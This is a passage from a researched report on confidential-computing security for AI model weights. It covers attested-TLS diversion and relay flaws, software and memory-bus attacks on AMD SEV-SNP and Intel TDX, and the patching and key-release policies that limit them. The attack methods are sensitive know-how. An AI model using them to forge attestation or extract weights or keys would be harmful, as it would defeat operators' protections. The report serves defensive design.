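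*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed Intel's RA-TLS, which prepares the attestation report before the handshake, and TLS-a, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft that produces it during the handshake. Both send the report instead of the usual certificate, so the client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is.

Suppose the company's key server connects to its VM at the cloud provider:

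1. An attacker on the network redirects the connection to a different machine, which runs an unmodified copy of the company's program in a genuine enclave.
2. That enclave answers the company's nonce with a valid report. The signature, the measurement, the firmware version and the public key are all correct.
3. The company sends the key that decrypts its weights.

This diversion attack does little harm if the other enclave is sound, because the attacker still cannot read what arrives there. But if the attacker has compromised that enclave's machine, for instance with a device on its memory bus, they can read the weights. Sardar and colleagues point out that one compromised enclave anywhere in the world could undermine every connection of this kind.

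*Insights from Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols* (Sardar, 2025) compares RA-TLS and TLS-a against 11 security goals. The modelled version of RA-TLS met four and TLS-a met five. Both protected the keys and the contents of the attestation report, but neither authenticated the server. The remedy is to restore a certificate that identifies the machine, give the machine a matching long-term key in a security chip, and have the server sign the handshake with that key too. All five tested variants of this remedy restored authentication.

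### Seven bindings that fail

A separate result concerns relay attacks. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) conflated the two results. In a relay attack, the client accepts a genuine enclave's report but shares its encryption keys with the attacker. To prevent this, a protocol has to bind the report to the connection by putting some value from the connection into the report-data field.

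Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested seven such values in ProVerif. They started from a protocol in which they had already fixed diversion. The property they wanted was, in outline:

Client accepts report *e* with secret *x*, and server issues *e* with secret *y* ⇒ *x* = *y*

The two sides of the connection must hold the same secret. None of the seven candidates prevented relay attacks. They were the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, a value derived from the client's opening message, the server's public key, and three combinations of these.

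The binding determines what the attacker needs. If the report contains only a nonce, the attacker forwards the nonce to a genuine enclave, collects the report and returns it with the attacker's own key. If the report contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key, a temporary key generated by the enclave. The attacker can then run a handshake with the client, sign it with the stolen key and present the enclave's report. The earlier key-release example, which hashed a nonce together with the VM's public key, uses one of the seven combinations and stops only attackers who lack the private key.

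Sardar and colleagues would prefer to bind the report to the key that encrypts the application's data, so that an attack would need more than a stolen signing key. A report sent during the handshake cannot be bound to this data key, because both sides compute the key from all the handshake messages up to the server's last one, and the report is one of those messages. The enclave therefore has to finish the report before the data key exists, and can at best bind it to an earlier key that protects the rest of the handshake. A report sent after the handshake can include a value derived from the data key.

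The flaw's severity depends mainly on how an attacker would get the private key. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says that exploitation requires extracting the key through physical access, a processor flaw or a side channel. An attacker who can do that may be able to steal the enclave's other secrets too. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, reply that keys can also leak because of poor random numbers, faulty software or malicious provisioning. They cite a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random values while reporting success. By contrast, *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for proving who owns a machine, treats a design that binds the server's certificate as robust, because under its assumptions only a physical attack would expose the key.

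Where a design uses only a nonce, the attack works over the network and the flaw is severe. For the other designs, the result shows that a small leak can have large consequences, because a private key of a few dozen bytes lets the attacker impersonate the enclave and is much easier to steal unnoticed than a terabyte of weights. The flaw's official severity is 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues contrast this with lower scores for several hardware attacks and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores don't support that conclusion well, because some of the physical attacks on their list have no score.

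### Affected systems and the repairs

The vulnerability record covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform, on both TDX and SEV-SNP. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* acknowledges the finding and names Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and a demonstration from the Confidential Computing Consortium as also vulnerable. OffSeq (2026), a threat-intelligence service, lists the Contrast flaw separately as CVE-2026-100835, affecting versions before 1.16.0. Sardar writes in a talk abstract, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, that the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's system extensively without discovering the attacks.

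Cocos AI has since changed its protocol to bind the report to the handshake key, as Oina and Miladinovic describe in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*. This is the strongest binding available during a handshake, but it is weaker than the one Sardar and colleagues want. In August 2026, Cocos AI published two more advisories, both with a severity of 9.1. One concerned code that could accept an SEV-SNP report with an empty report-data field, and a better binding in the protocol does not help if the program never checks it.

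Van Lare (2026) rightly points out in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the research does not break the hardware or the signatures on reports. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative that attests each enclave first, gives a shared secret only to those that pass, and builds the connection from that secret. A machine running the same image in a genuine enclave can also attest, and would receive the secret unless someone checks which machine is requesting it. Van Lare's claim that this design makes diversion impossible, because an impostor machine "could not attest", does not hold in that case.

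The IETF's SEAT working group is addressing the problem. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, requires attestation to work alongside TLS's normal server authentication and calls for formal analysis in parallel with the specification. Sardar (2026) describes SEAT as the first IETF group with formal analysis in its charter. The TLS-a draft was withdrawn in July 2026, but *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) proposes a successor that keeps attestation inside the handshake and adds a later round. Sardar and colleagues argue that the later round may stop relays but leaves the attestation inside the handshake with no purpose.

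Their own proposal attests only after the handshake. According to the minutes in IETF's *SEAT*, it ties the report to the connection with exported authenticators, an existing way to authenticate over an open TLS connection, and adds a new extension to carry the report. The rationale was sound, but formal analysis of the proposal was still under way in April 2026. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes an alternative, TLSLatch, which attests the value that the server contributes to the current connection's shared secret and holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. It needs no changes to the application, but it was tested on Hygon's confidential VMs, not on TDX or SEV-SNP.

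### What two enclaves would have to check

In the split design, a weights enclave and a governance enclave check each other's reports over a network that the host controls, so the host can redirect either one's connection. Suppose the company also runs a test copy of its governance enclave, with the same program but a policy that allows everything. The host can connect the production weights enclave to the test copy without breaking the hardware's security. Both copies of the governance enclave have the same measurement, so the weights enclave accepts the test copy's answer when it checks whether its licence is still valid.

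| Fact to check | Why the weights enclave needs it | Why the governance enclave needs it | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which copy of the program | Another copy may hold a laxer policy | Another copy may send requests that the real agent never made | A certificate for a long-term key that the owner gave to this VM |
| Which machine | A broken machine can forge answers | A broken machine exposes the weights if this enclave releases their key | Chip identity, compared with a list |
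| Who owns the machine | An unknown owner may tamper with it physically | The same | An endorsement from the owner or the chip vendor |
| Where the machine is | Approvals may have to come from an agreed site | A licence may restrict where the model runs | Evidence that ties the machine to a data centre |

The certificate distinguishes the test copy if that copy has a different key. It does not distinguish two VMs that the host starts from the same disk, because both have the same key. Only a counter or log outside the host's control can do that.

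Checking chip identity limits the damage from a compromised machine. Each SEV-SNP chip normally signs with its own key, so an attacker who extracts the key from a chip that is not on the company's list gains nothing. If both enclaves are supposed to share a server, each can compare the chip identity in the other's report with its own. Neither check is possible if the cloud provider uses the alternative AMD key that hides the chip's identity. The company also needs a trustworthy way to compile the list, a question IETF participants have raised.

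A list of the provider's machines does not stop the provider from sending a chosen customer to a compromised one. The blog post *Move fast, make shit* observes that a provider controls which machine runs each job, so it can pick the one whose secrets someone has extracted. In the model by Sardar and colleagues, the infrastructure provider's machines hold the long-term keys that identify them, so a certificate from the provider would cover the compromised machine as well as the others.

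Ownership checks have a similar limit. *TEE Anchor* treats diversion as a threat only when it leads to a machine where physical attacks are feasible, and rules this out by proving which organisation owns the machine. That works for a company that trusts the security of its provider's buildings, but it would not catch the test copy, which may run on the right organisation's hardware. An inspector who suspects the owner needs to know where the machine is and whether anyone other than the owner has guarded it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses location by seeking assurance of which data centre runs a confidential VM.

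The formal results cover authentication in only one direction between the two enclaves. In the relay analysis, Sardar and colleagues model a client that authenticates a server and make no claims about other configurations. SEAT's charter includes mutual attestation, so its eventual standard should cover both directions. Until someone analyses that protocol in both directions, designers of a two-enclave system would be relying on a combination of checks that nobody has proved secure.

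## Software attacks by a malicious host

Intel and AMD promise that a hostile hypervisor cannot read or change a confidential VM. Researchers test this by taking the cloud provider's place on a real server and attacking a VM from outside. Between October 2025 and November 2026, they published five software-only attacks that completely broke SEV-SNP. The best evidence on TDX, from a joint review by Google and Intel and from Intel's security advisories, also includes a complete break.

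### Attacks on AMD's start-up and memory routing

The RMP, SEV-SNP's record of which VM owns each page, sits in main memory and has entries for its own pages, which stops the hypervisor from editing the table. But the table is empty when a server starts. Schlüter called this a catch-22 in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, because the RMP needs protection while the PSP fills it in, and only the RMP can provide that protection.

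*RMPocalypse* (2025) showed that a hypervisor could corrupt the table with a single well-timed 8-byte write during this interval. The attack affects Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, the three processor generations that support SEV-SNP, and it defeats secrecy, integrity and attestation.

The later attacks targeted the path between the PSP and main memory. AMD's Infinity Fabric, the interconnect inside the chip, uses routing rules to send each read or write to main memory or to a device such as a graphics card. The PSP sets the rules for memory, while the server's boot firmware (its UEFI, or BIOS) sets those for devices, because the motherboard's maker knows which devices the board has. AMD treats this firmware as untrusted, so SEV-SNP is supposed to remain secure even if the operator rewrites it.

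Schlüter, Wech and Shinde found in *FABRICKED* that boot firmware cannot change the memory rules, but that the device rules take precedence over them. Malicious firmware can therefore divert the PSP's writes away from memory. Start-up appears to succeed, but part of the RMP stays blank and does not keep the hypervisor out. The researchers installed modified boot firmware on their own server, and SEV-SNP switched on as usual. SEV-SNP does not verify that firmware, so an attestation report would not warn a customer about it. Tom's Hardware gives the attack's success rate as 100 percent in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

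*Mior* uses a different routing flaw and also gets past the PSP's checks. The researchers, from ETH Zurich, believe that the PSP reads back what it has written, so it would detect writes that were simply dropped. They therefore diverted the writes to a graphics card they controlled, which could return the expected values, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts on one EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 processor. The researchers consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially vulnerable but did not test them, because they had no setup for changing the boot firmware on those processors.

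The BreakFAST attack requires control of only the hypervisor. Infinity Fabric gives each request a privilege level from 0, the highest, to 7. The PSP's requests have level 0 and the hypervisor's have level 7, which prevents the hypervisor from accessing the settings that protect VMs. But the PSP also does routine jobs for the hypervisor, such as moving a page of memory. *BREAKFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, shows that the PSP uses level 0 for these jobs too, and that the hypervisor can redirect the resulting writes to the chip's control settings. This is a confused deputy attack, in which someone without authority gets an authorised party to act for them. The attack switched off the check that keeps devices out of confidential VMs' memory. It took 1 to 25 milliseconds and worked every time.

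| Attack | What the attacker controls | Assumption that failed | Hardware | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse (October 2025) | Hypervisor | Nobody else can write to the RMP while the PSP fills it in | Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 | One 8-byte write is enough |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Hypervisor and boot firmware | The PSP's writes reach main memory | AMD EPYC | 100% |
| BreakFAST (May 2026) | Hypervisor | Jobs the PSP does for the hypervisor touch only main memory | EPYC 9334 (Zen 4) and EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | 100% |
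| Mior (November 2026) | Hypervisor, boot firmware and a PCIe device | The values the PSP reads back come from main memory | EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | 1,000 of 1,000 |

A fifth attack, *Staleus* (2026), made the PSP and the main processor cores read different contents from the same memory. The hypervisor could then forge a VM's metadata, and it gained read and write access to a VM that had passed attestation.

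These attacks worked because the PSP relied on memory routing that untrusted software could influence. The PSP ran AMD's own firmware and sent its writes to the right addresses, and none of the attacks broke AMD's encryption or stole a signing key.

Each fix so far has addressed only one route of attack. Mior does not rely on the flaw Fabricked used, and it works on firmware from both before and after that flaw was fixed. Giersfeld and colleagues treat the interconnect attacks as a class and recommend architectural changes as well as stop-gap patches. Their analysis of the causes suggests two: limiting the PSP to the privilege each job needs, and making it impossible for device addresses to overlap with memory. More attacks of this type seem likely until AMD makes such changes.

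### What a forged report does to key release

Fabricked, BreakFAST and Mior each gave the attacker two abilities, and either one is enough to defeat the key-release scheme that protects model weights.

One attack uses debug access. The company's key server may check a report from its VM, see that debugging is off, and release the key. The hypervisor can then turn debugging on and have the PSP decrypt the VM's memory. In Mior, this worked even with ciphertext hiding enabled, because the PSP hands over decrypted memory.

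The other ability is forging a measurement. The operator starts a VM with a malicious program and replaces that VM's recorded measurement with the one for the company's loader. The PSP then signs a report with the false measurement. The report has a genuine signature, the expected measurement and a fresh nonce, so the key server sends the data encryption key (DEK) to the malicious program. The operator already stores the encrypted weights, so it can decrypt them with this 32-byte key without attacking the company's real VM.

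With the same forgery, the operator's program would obtain a governance enclave's signing key, or permission to request signatures if the key is in an HSM. Keeping weights and governance in separate VMs on one AMD server does not protect against this attack, because the operator can forge both measurements.

The attacks differ in how easily an outsider could use them. A cloud provider meets all of Mior's requirements because it controls its servers' boot firmware and can choose which cards to install. An intruder who controls only the hypervisor would also have to replace the boot firmware and restart the server, which the provider might notice. BreakFAST requires only the hypervisor, so it is more worrying as an outsider's attack. The Mior paper argues that AMD's threat model permits changing the firmware: "AMD explicitly distrusts the UEFI, thus an attacker can modify the UEFI."

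### Leaks through shared parts of the processor

Other attacks leave the RMP intact and collect data that the processor leaks during execution. Skyfall, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google published in November 2026, builds on Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of AMD flaws made public in July 2025.

To save time, an AMD processor uses a short hash of an address to predict where in its cache the data is, then checks the prediction. Two addresses can have the same hash, so the processor may briefly work with the wrong data, and the timing of later instructions can reveal what it was. *SKYFALL* reports that the processor also computes these hashes for physical and internal addresses, which gives privileged software a way to reach data it should not be able to read. For example, when a VM fails to start, the processor skips the usual clean-up and leaves part of the VM's saved state in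 the cache.

Skyfall recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from a test VM. To recover the key, the experiment used a VM kernel modified to pause while the key was in the registers. According to the paper, a real attacker could instead use SEV-Step, a known technique for running a VM one step at a time, but the experiment didn't include that step. Skyfall can also read a VM's memory to a very limited extent, but the paper does not show that a host can copy a model's weights out of memory.

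An attacker who obtains only the disk key can still decrypt weights stored on that disk. The DEK also lets an attacker decrypt the weights, so the loader should erase it from memory and registers as soon as it has decrypted them. A governance enclave needs its signing key for every approval, so it cannot erase the key, which is another reason to keep it in an HSM.

StackWarp can expose signing keys by corrupting a VM's computation. A hypervisor can use an undocumented control bit to shift the stack pointer, the register that holds the address of a program's current working data (The Hacker News, 2026). The researchers used this to recover an RSA-2048 private key from a single faulty signature. The attacker has to run code on the same processor core as the VM at the same time, which requires multithreading. An AMD attestation report shows whether a VM's policy allows multithreading, so a key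 server can refuse to give a signing key to a VM that allows it.

At the hypervisor's request, the PSP moves a VM's data to a new address and re-encrypts it. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) showed that a hypervisor can work out the data by choosing the addresses and comparing the ciphertexts, because AMD's encryption is deterministic. The researchers leaked kernel memory, cryptographic keys and users' passwords, and hijacked a web session. Ciphertext hiding should prevent this comparison.

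AMD does not regard most side channels as failures of SEV-SNP:

- In AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, the company places attacks through cache and bandwidth controls outside its threat model.
- AMD's *SNPeek* replies to a toolkit that measures how much a workload leaks on production hardware. AMD classes the techniques as already known.
- GhostFetch observes the prefetcher, which loads data the processor expects to need. According to AMD's *Prefetcher Side Channel Attack*, it needs several runs and works only on code whose branches or memory accesses depend on a secret.
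- PowerHooK extracts bytes of encryption keys from power readings. AMD replies that the attack needs access to the processor's power-measurement interface, and points to a supported SEV-SNP configuration.

These replies are consistent with AMD's published promises, but they make the software's owner responsible for preventing the leaks. How hard that is depends on the model. Ordinary neural-network code reads the weights in the same order whatever their values, so a trace of memory addresses reveals little about them. A decision tree is more exposed because it runs a series of tests on the input, and the path through the code shows the result of each test.

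TrEEStealer exploits this to steal a model's parameters. The attacker sends queries to a decision tree inside an enclave and observes which branches the program takes, using single-stepping on AMD SEV and the processor's branch history on Intel SGX. Combining the branch information with the model's answers recovers the tree with fewer queries than the answers alone would require. The attack breaks the model's confidentiality but not its integrity or the enclave's attestation. Vendors cannot easily patch this kind of leak, and the usual remedy is to rewrite the inference code so that it takes the same path for every input. The result is weak evidence about large language models, because their weights do not determine branches in this way.

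### Reviews of Intel TDX

Google's cloud security team and Intel's INT31 research group spent five months in 2025 reviewing version 1.5 of the TDX module, according to Windows Report's *Intel TDX Gets Major Security Upgrade Following Google Collaboration*. The review included live migration, which moves a running trust domain from one server to another. The teams found five vulnerabilities, which Intel has patched, and 35 lesser weaknesses.

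The most serious vulnerability was in live migration. An article on longform.social describes how a malicious host could change a domain's attributes from "migratable" to "debug" during migration and then read its entire decrypted state. The host could use that state to build another domain or keep watching the original. For the domain's owner, this is as bad as Mior's debug attack, but the cause is different: the TDX module, which is supposed to enforce the domain's attributes, let the host change them. A company that never needs to move running VMs can probably avoid this risk by not making them migratable.

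On February 10, 2026, Intel released updates for the TDX module, including a fix for a race condition (a flaw in the timing of operations) that might have let a hypervisor gain privileges (Intel, 2026). On August 11, Intel fixed more flaws in the module, including faulty authentication. It rated both advisories high severity.

Two more advisories from August 11 concern the hardware. Intel issued microcode, the low-level code that controls a processor's circuits, because some Xeon 6 processors mishandled overlaps between protected memory ranges. The attacker works from System Management Mode, a privileged mode that boot firmware sets up. The advisory does not describe a working attack, but AMD's problem also involved untrusted firmware and overlapping memory ranges. The other flaw, which Intel rates medium, could disclose information because an access control was too coarse.

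In November, the migration software again had vulnerabilities. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported more than 200 new vulnerabilities across Intel and AMD products, including critical ones in TDX software. OffSeq's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026) lists three critical flaws in MigTD, the trust domain that handles authentication when another domain migrates, including one that could let an attacker run code remotely.

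Intel rated another MigTD flaw, an authentication bypass, 9.3 out of 10 for severity. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-44685* (2026) lists no known exploitation and says that an attacker needs high privileges on the machine. A hostile host administrator already has those privileges, so the requirement is less reassuring here than it would be on an ordinary server.

TDX also leaks through side channels. *TDXRay* combines four techniques that let the host trace a trust domain's memory accesses. According to AMD's bulletin on the paper, the techniques can locate accesses to within a page or a single 64-byte cache line. AMD considers the techniques already known and outside SEV-SNP's threat model.

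### Why TDX has fewer published breaks

Researchers have published fewer complete software breaks of TDX than of SEV-SNP, and Intel's design may be part of the reason. AMD lets the motherboard maker's firmware program many routing rules and relies on the PSP to check the result. Intel supplies signed, trusted software to configure each type of platform, which should make an attack like Fabricked harder.

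There is better evidence that researchers have studied TDX less. Schlüter and colleagues considered both vendors' interconnects at the start of the work that led to Fabricked. They gave up on Intel because its checks are proprietary and undocumented, and chose AMD because it had published documentation and source code. *BreakFAST* likewise notes that nobody has fully studied Intel's equivalent components for this kind of attack. The five attacks on SEV-SNP also come mostly from one research group, so the count partly reflects what that group chose to work on.

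Reviewers have found serious flaws in the parts of TDX they examined closely. An earlier Google review confirmed 10, and the 2025 review found a way to read a domain's entire state. The TDX module is now probably one of the better-examined parts of either platform, but outsiders have examined Intel's hardware configuration checks far less. TDX's shorter list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that it is stronger than SEV-SNP. A company choosing between them would do better to compare how quickly each vendor's fixes reach the servers it rents.

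### Patches and the machines that still pass

After researchers report a flaw, the vendor must write a fix, server makers must package it, operators must install it, and verifiers must stop accepting machines without it. The first stages alone can take months. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, and it became public in April 2026. Giersfeld and colleagues reported BreakFAST on September 26, 2025, and agreed with AMD to publish on May 12, 2026. AMD accepted that BreakFAST was within SEV-SNP's threat model and issued an advisory with two vulnerability numbers.

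Mior and Skyfall became public before all the fixes were ready. AMD dates the PSP firmware for Mior and the microcode for Skyfall to August 12, 2026. It planned to give server makers the complete platform firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior, with fixes for embedded processors later. Customers then have to get a BIOS update from their server maker. Details of both attacks came out in the week of November 13, so a malicious operator could read how Mior worked before the platform firmware against it was due.

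Installing the fix protects a customer from intruders who attack the patched server. It does much less against the operator, who can leave another server unpatched. If the customer's key server still accepts the old firmware version, the operator can start a malicious VM on the unpatched server, forge the measurement and receive the key. The attestation report still contains the correct firmware version, so the key server could prevent this by rejecting old versions.

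The company closes this gap by raising the minimum TCB version in its key-release policy. If it does so on the day the fix appears, none of the provider's servers qualify, and no VM that restarts can get its key. Waiting until the last server is patched leaves the company exposed until then. A reasonable compromise is to raise the minimum as soon as the patched servers can carry the company's workload. For especially valuable weights, it may be better to raise it immediately and accept the outage.

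Requiring a higher version number helps only if that number shows that the particular fix is active. AMD has begun to report some fixes separately. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2, 2025, for a flaw that needs physical access, and identifies a bit in the attestation report's platform information that reports the fix. A verifier can require that bit as well as a minimum version. On TDX, the verifier may have to check several components, because Intel's 2026 fixes covered the TDX module, the processor's microcode and MigTD. It should also fetch Intel's list of current versions as soon as an advisory appears, even if its cached copy hasn't expired.

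When an attacker has extracted a chip's signing key, the vendor can revoke that chip's certificate, and verifiers that check for revocations will reject its reports. Mior doesn't require a stolen key, and the new firmware fixes affected chips, so revoking them all would take working servers out of service for no benefit. Raising the minimum firmware version rejects the vulnerable firmware and leaves patched machines usable.

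Neither measure undoes a theft that has already happened. After a flaw like Mior, the company should replace any signing key that a vulnerable server could have exposed and review the approvals made with it. It can also replace the DEK, but that won't protect weights already copied. The company can't tell from old attestation reports whether a theft took place, because a forged report from the vulnerable period has a valid signature and the expected measurement, just as a genuine one does.

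## Physical attacks on server memory

Intel and AMD can block many software attacks with new firmware, but they have no firmware fix for attacks by someone who opens a server and puts a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its socket. The board can record the traffic between the processor and that module, and some boards can also interfere with it. Between October 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four such attacks, using equipment that cost from under $50 to about $1,000. The attacks work because memory encryption on large servers lacks two protections that Intel's first enclaves had.

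### What an attacker on the memory bus can see and change

Suppose a governance enclave keeps two values in memory. Block 1 holds a flag that is 1 while an approval is waiting, and block 2 holds the payment agent's remaining budget. The processor encrypts each block as

C = Enc(key, address, value)

On Intel's servers as well as AMD's, this encryption is deterministic: the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. With short made-up ciphertexts, the memory might look like this at three moments:

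| Moment | Flag | Ciphertext in block 1 | Budget | Ciphertext in block 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7F | $10,000 | C2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3A | $10,000 | C2 |
| 3 | 0 | 7F | $6,000 | 91 |

An attacker on the memory bus sees only ciphertext, but can tell that the flag changed and then changed back. If the attacker learns the flag's value once, perhaps by submitting a request, they can recognize that value whenever the same ciphertext reappears. AMD's ciphertext hiding does not prevent this because it limits what the hypervisor can read through the memory controller, while an interposer reads the bus directly.

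The method works best on data with few possible values. Model weights are a poor target because the cipher encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and a block that size holds eight two-byte weights, which have too many possible combinations to list. Signing keys are a better target because signing code often splits a key into short pieces and uses each piece to pick an entry from a small table. An attacker who recognises the entries can work out the key.

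Encryption also does not show whether a value is current. After moment 3, the attacker can put the old ciphertext C2 back into block 2. The processor decrypts it without error and reads $10,000, so the agent can spend the same $4,000 again. An authentication code does not prevent this, because the attacker can restore the old code too (*SecScale*, 2024). The effect is the same as restoring an old disk, except that the VM does not have to restart.

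### Why Intel gave up the stronger protection

A version number for each block would solve both problems. If the processor mixes the number into the encryption, equal values no longer produce equal ciphertexts. If it also checks the number on every read, it detects an old block. But the attacker must not be able to restore old version numbers either, and the chip has room for only a few. The rest must be stored in main memory, where they need version numbers of their own, and so on until the remaining few fit on the chip.

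This tree of numbers takes up a lot of space. If each block of version numbers covers eight blocks below it, the first level needs an eighth of the memory, the next an eighth of that, and the total is

1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7

For one terabyte of data, that is about 143 gigabytes. In the worst case, the processor also has to fetch about ten extra blocks to check a single read.

Intel's first SGX processors had a tree like this. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains why the company removed it for servers. Adding storage on the chip would have increased the protected memory only in proportion. Adding a level to the tree would have increased it eightfold but required more memory reads, which already slowed programs that used a lot of protected memory. Dropping the tree helped raise the limit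 on protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues).

Johnson and colleagues stated that, against an attacker with hardware, the server version of SGX provides neither integrity nor replay protection, and keeps data secret only if the attacker sees the ciphertext just once. This stops a thief who removes the memory modules and reads them elsewhere, but not an interposer that stays in place while the data changes.

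### Four attacks and what they cost

An earlier attack, BadRAM, needed one-time access to a memory module and about $10 of equipment. It created aliases, pairs of addresses that lead to the same place in memory, and used them to break SEV-SNP's attestation (De Meulemeester and Wilke, *BadRAM*, 2025). AMD responded with a check for aliases at start-up, which Intel's platforms also run. Battering RAM gets past that check because its interposer creates aliases only after start-up. The table's details of the two DDR4 attacks come mainly from Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment.

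| Attack | Equipment | Hardware attacked | What the interposer does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (October 2025) | Under $50 | DDR4 servers with SGX or SEV-SNP | Redirects memory traffic | Reading and writing of SGX memory; false SEV-SNP attestation |
| WireTap (October 2025) | About $1,000 | DDR4 servers with SGX | Listens | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR5 servers with SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP | Listens | An Intel attestation key; a signing key from inside an SEV-SNP VM |
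| DDRop (September 2026) | $159 in parts | DDR5 servers with SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP | Discards writes | False TDX attestation; access to a victim's TDX VM; stale data on SEV-SNP |

Intel's 2025 security announcement, *TEE.fail*, describes the first two attacks as specific to third-generation Xeon platforms with DDR4 memory. TDX servers use DDR5, so the TEE.fail attack was the first of the four to affect TDX.

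Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, according to Chuang and colleagues, who built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. DDRop's $159 figure assumes a batch of ten and excludes development and assembly, which must have cost far more than the parts. But De Meulemeester and colleagues have released the board designs and firmware, so the next attacker does not have to repeat the development.

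The DDR5 attacks also require control of the host's software, which a malicious cloud operator already has. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news account that TEE.fail takes three minutes. DDRop takes minutes to install in a single visit, and the attacker can do everything else through software. It also runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers were easier to notice because they had to slow the memory down.

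### What an attacker can do with a stolen attestation key

An attacker who reads one VM's memory gets that VM's secrets. An Intel attestation key is much more valuable to an attacker, because they can use it to sign attestations for enclaves that do not exist.

An Intel platform's quotes depend on its Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which an SGX enclave on the server holds. Chuang and colleagues extracted a PCK through the memory bus from a machine with "UpToDate" status, meaning it had all of Intel's patches. They could then use any computer to sign attestation reports with any contents.

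A cloud provider that does this to one of its servers can get the company's weights without an enclave. An ordinary program can write and sign a report that passes every check, and the company's key server then encrypts the weight key for the provider.

Raising the minimum firmware version does not block the stolen key, because the key came from a fully patched machine. Intel can revoke the key's certificate, but only if someone discovers the theft. Until then, the key keeps working, even after the attacker removes the interposer.

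An attacker also needs to compromise only one machine when many machines share the same key. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose nodes all keep the same master key in SGX enclaves. They tapped a single node and obtained the key that protected the whole network. A company that runs its model on a hundred servers has a similar problem if every enclave receives the same data encryption key.

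The false CPU reports also undermine GPU attestation, which relies on the VM to pass on the right GPU's report. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation report from a GPU in a different computer as their own and passed the check while running the work with no TEE protection. One application they tested this way was a front end for a language model, whose users could have checked valid-looking reports for both the CPU and the GPU while the operator read their prompts.

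TEE.fail can extract Intel's attestation keys because they pass through main memory, but it did not forge AMD reports, which the PSP signs inside the processor. On a Zen 5 server with ciphertext hiding, it instead recovered a signing key that a confidential VM was using. The signing code was constant-time, so it took the same steps whatever the key was. This protects against an attacker who watches branches or timing, but not against one who can recognise the data itself. A governance enclave that signs approvals with a key in its own memory is exposed in the same way on either platform, which is another reason to keep the key in an HSM.

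Intel's plan to move quote signing from SGX into TDX would not fix the problem by itself. If the signing key still passes through main memory under deterministic encryption, an attacker with access to the memory bus could try to extract it.

### DDRop on TDX and on SEV-SNP

DDRop drops selected memory writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls it the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. De Meulemeester and colleagues used the dropped writes to let their own trust domain access any physical address on the server. The attacks this access allowed depended on whose VM they targeted and on the integrity mode.

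To read someone else's VM, the attackers switched on its debug flag, which TDX keeps off in production. The flag sits in data encrypted with the victim's key, so they could only scramble it, but each attempt had a 50 percent chance of setting the flag. The hypervisor then copied the victim's memory in readable form and restored the original data. The victim kept running, and its attestation status did not change. The attack works under logical integrity, the default mode, which uses a single bit to record whether a line of memory belongs to a trust domain, but not which one. Cryptographic integrity should stop the attack, because data altered under a different key would fail the check.

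The attackers could also falsify the measurement of their own VM. They started a trust domain with a program of their choice and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate program. The TDX module then issued a valid report with the false measurement. Cryptographic integrity does not stop this, because the attackers' own key encrypts the record and the altered data passes the check.

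For model weights, the second attack is more serious. The company's key server would accept the false measurement and release the data encryption key, just as it would after a software attack like *Mior*. Cryptographic integrity would not stop an operator with a DDRop board from obtaining the weights, but it is still worth requiring because it protects prompts and keys that are already in a running VM. Intel (2025) adds that it helps against alias attacks such as Battering RAM, and that fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors with performance cores offer it.

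On SEV-SNP, DDRop can leave old, attacker-chosen data in a protected VM's memory, but De Meulemeester and colleagues report forged attestation only for TDX. The RMP does not detect the stale data because it records who owns a page, not how recent its contents are. In the governance example, the enclave might record a $4,000 payment, lose that write, and read its old $10,000 budget when it next fetches the value from memory. The damage depends on which data the attacker keeps out of date.

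### The dispute over physical attacks

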